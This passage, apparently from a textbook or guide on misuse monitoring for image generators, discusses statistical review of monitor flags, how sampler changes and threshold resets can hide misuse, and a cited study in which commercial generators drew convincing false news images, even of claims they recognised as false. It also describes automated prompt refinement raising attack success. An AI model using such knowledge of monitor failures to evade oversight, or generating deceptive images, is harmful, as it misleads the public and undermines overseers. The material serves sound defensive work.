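| 12 | 0.24% | 0.11% to 0.37% |
| 25 | 0.50% | 0.32% to 0.68% |
| 120 | 2.40% | 2.13% to 2.67% |

With 25 violations among the 200 reviewed flags, the whole range lies just above the old figure. This is some evidence of an increase, but not overwhelming, because the old 60% was itself an estimate. If that estimate also came from 200 flags, the old share could have been anywhere from 0.27% to 0.33%. With 120 violations, precision would have held at 60% while flags rose eightfold, and there would be little doubt of an increase. Reviewing 800 flags instead of 200 would halve the width of the ranges and take a little over two hours at ten seconds a picture.

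The 12 violations don't rule out an increase in misuse either. The share of traffic that is both violating and flagged equals the base rate times the monitor's recall, and the new sampler may have changed the recall. If the monitor used to catch 90% of violating requests, the old base rate was 0.33%. If it now catches only 60%, the new base rate is 0.40%, so misuse has grown by a fifth even though the number of violating flags fell. The replay set includes 200 violating requests for measuring the recall. The output filter is another check, because it works on the finished pictures and should be much less sensitive to the sampler.

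A service that can run both samplers at once can do a cleaner test by keeping a random 5% of requests on the old sampler for a few days. If the flag rate stays at 0.5% for those requests but is 4% for the rest, the new sampler is the cause, because both groups come from the same users in the same week. If the rate rises in both groups, the traffic has changed.

The operator can fix this by collecting new harmless statistics under the new sampler and resetting the threshold, but someone has to remove violating requests from the sample first. Suppose the operator takes 5,000 recent requests and sets the threshold just below the ten highest scores to keep the old false-alarm rate of 0.2%. About 17 of those requests are violating, and a good monitor will give them most of the highest scores. The new threshold would then miss at least seven of the 17, or about 40% of the misuse.

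Resetting the threshold to keep the flag rate steady is even worse. If misuse doubled over a year and the operator raised the threshold each month to hold flags at 0.5%, the flag rate would not reflect the increase. The number to track is the estimated count of violating requests per million, based on regular random reviews that include some requests the monitor didn't flag.

A change can also break the monitor without raising any flags. In Kramár and colleagues' test, the averaging probe flagged fewer harmless prompts when they were long, but it missed nearly every attack. The replay should therefore run after every change to the system, including changes that seem to have reduced flags.

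### Misuse that the picture doesn't show

Some misuse would pass every step of this procedure because the picture contains nothing the service forbids. In *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied one kind, ordinary-looking pictures that present a false claim as fact. They wrote 1,000 false claims about subjects such as elections, diseases and disasters, and asked four commercial generators to present each one in ten formats, such as a newspaper page, a television broadcast, an official document or a phone alert.

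| Generator | False claims it recognised when asked | Requests that produced a convincing false picture |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagen 2.0 | 58.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 100% | 77.0% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash | 45.9% | 73.2% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 100% | 55.8% |

These requests used no disguise. When Ye and colleagues let software refine the prompts, the success rate rose above 95%.

A monitor for nudity or gore would not flag a picture of a newspaper. A builder could train a probe to detect newspaper pages, but it would score pages with true and false headlines much the same. A true page and a false one might differ by only one digit in a casualty figure, and whether that figure is correct depends on facts outside the picture.

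GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 recognised every claim as false but still drew most of them, so Ye and colleagues propose making the system check a claim before drawing it. The check acts on the request, where a language model can apply what it knows. It should help with these two systems, and less with the other two, which failed to recognise many of the claims as false. It will also block some innocent work, such as fake newspapers for a film or a teacher's example of a hoax.

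Other deceptive uses leave even less to check. A seller can post a flattering picture on a rental site to advertise a flat that doesn't exist, and a fraudster can use a pleasant portrait of an invented person on a dating profile. The prompt contains no claim that a language model could verify, and the same picture would be harmless in an advertisement. If the service that generated the picture ever learns of the misuse, it will probably be from a complaint.
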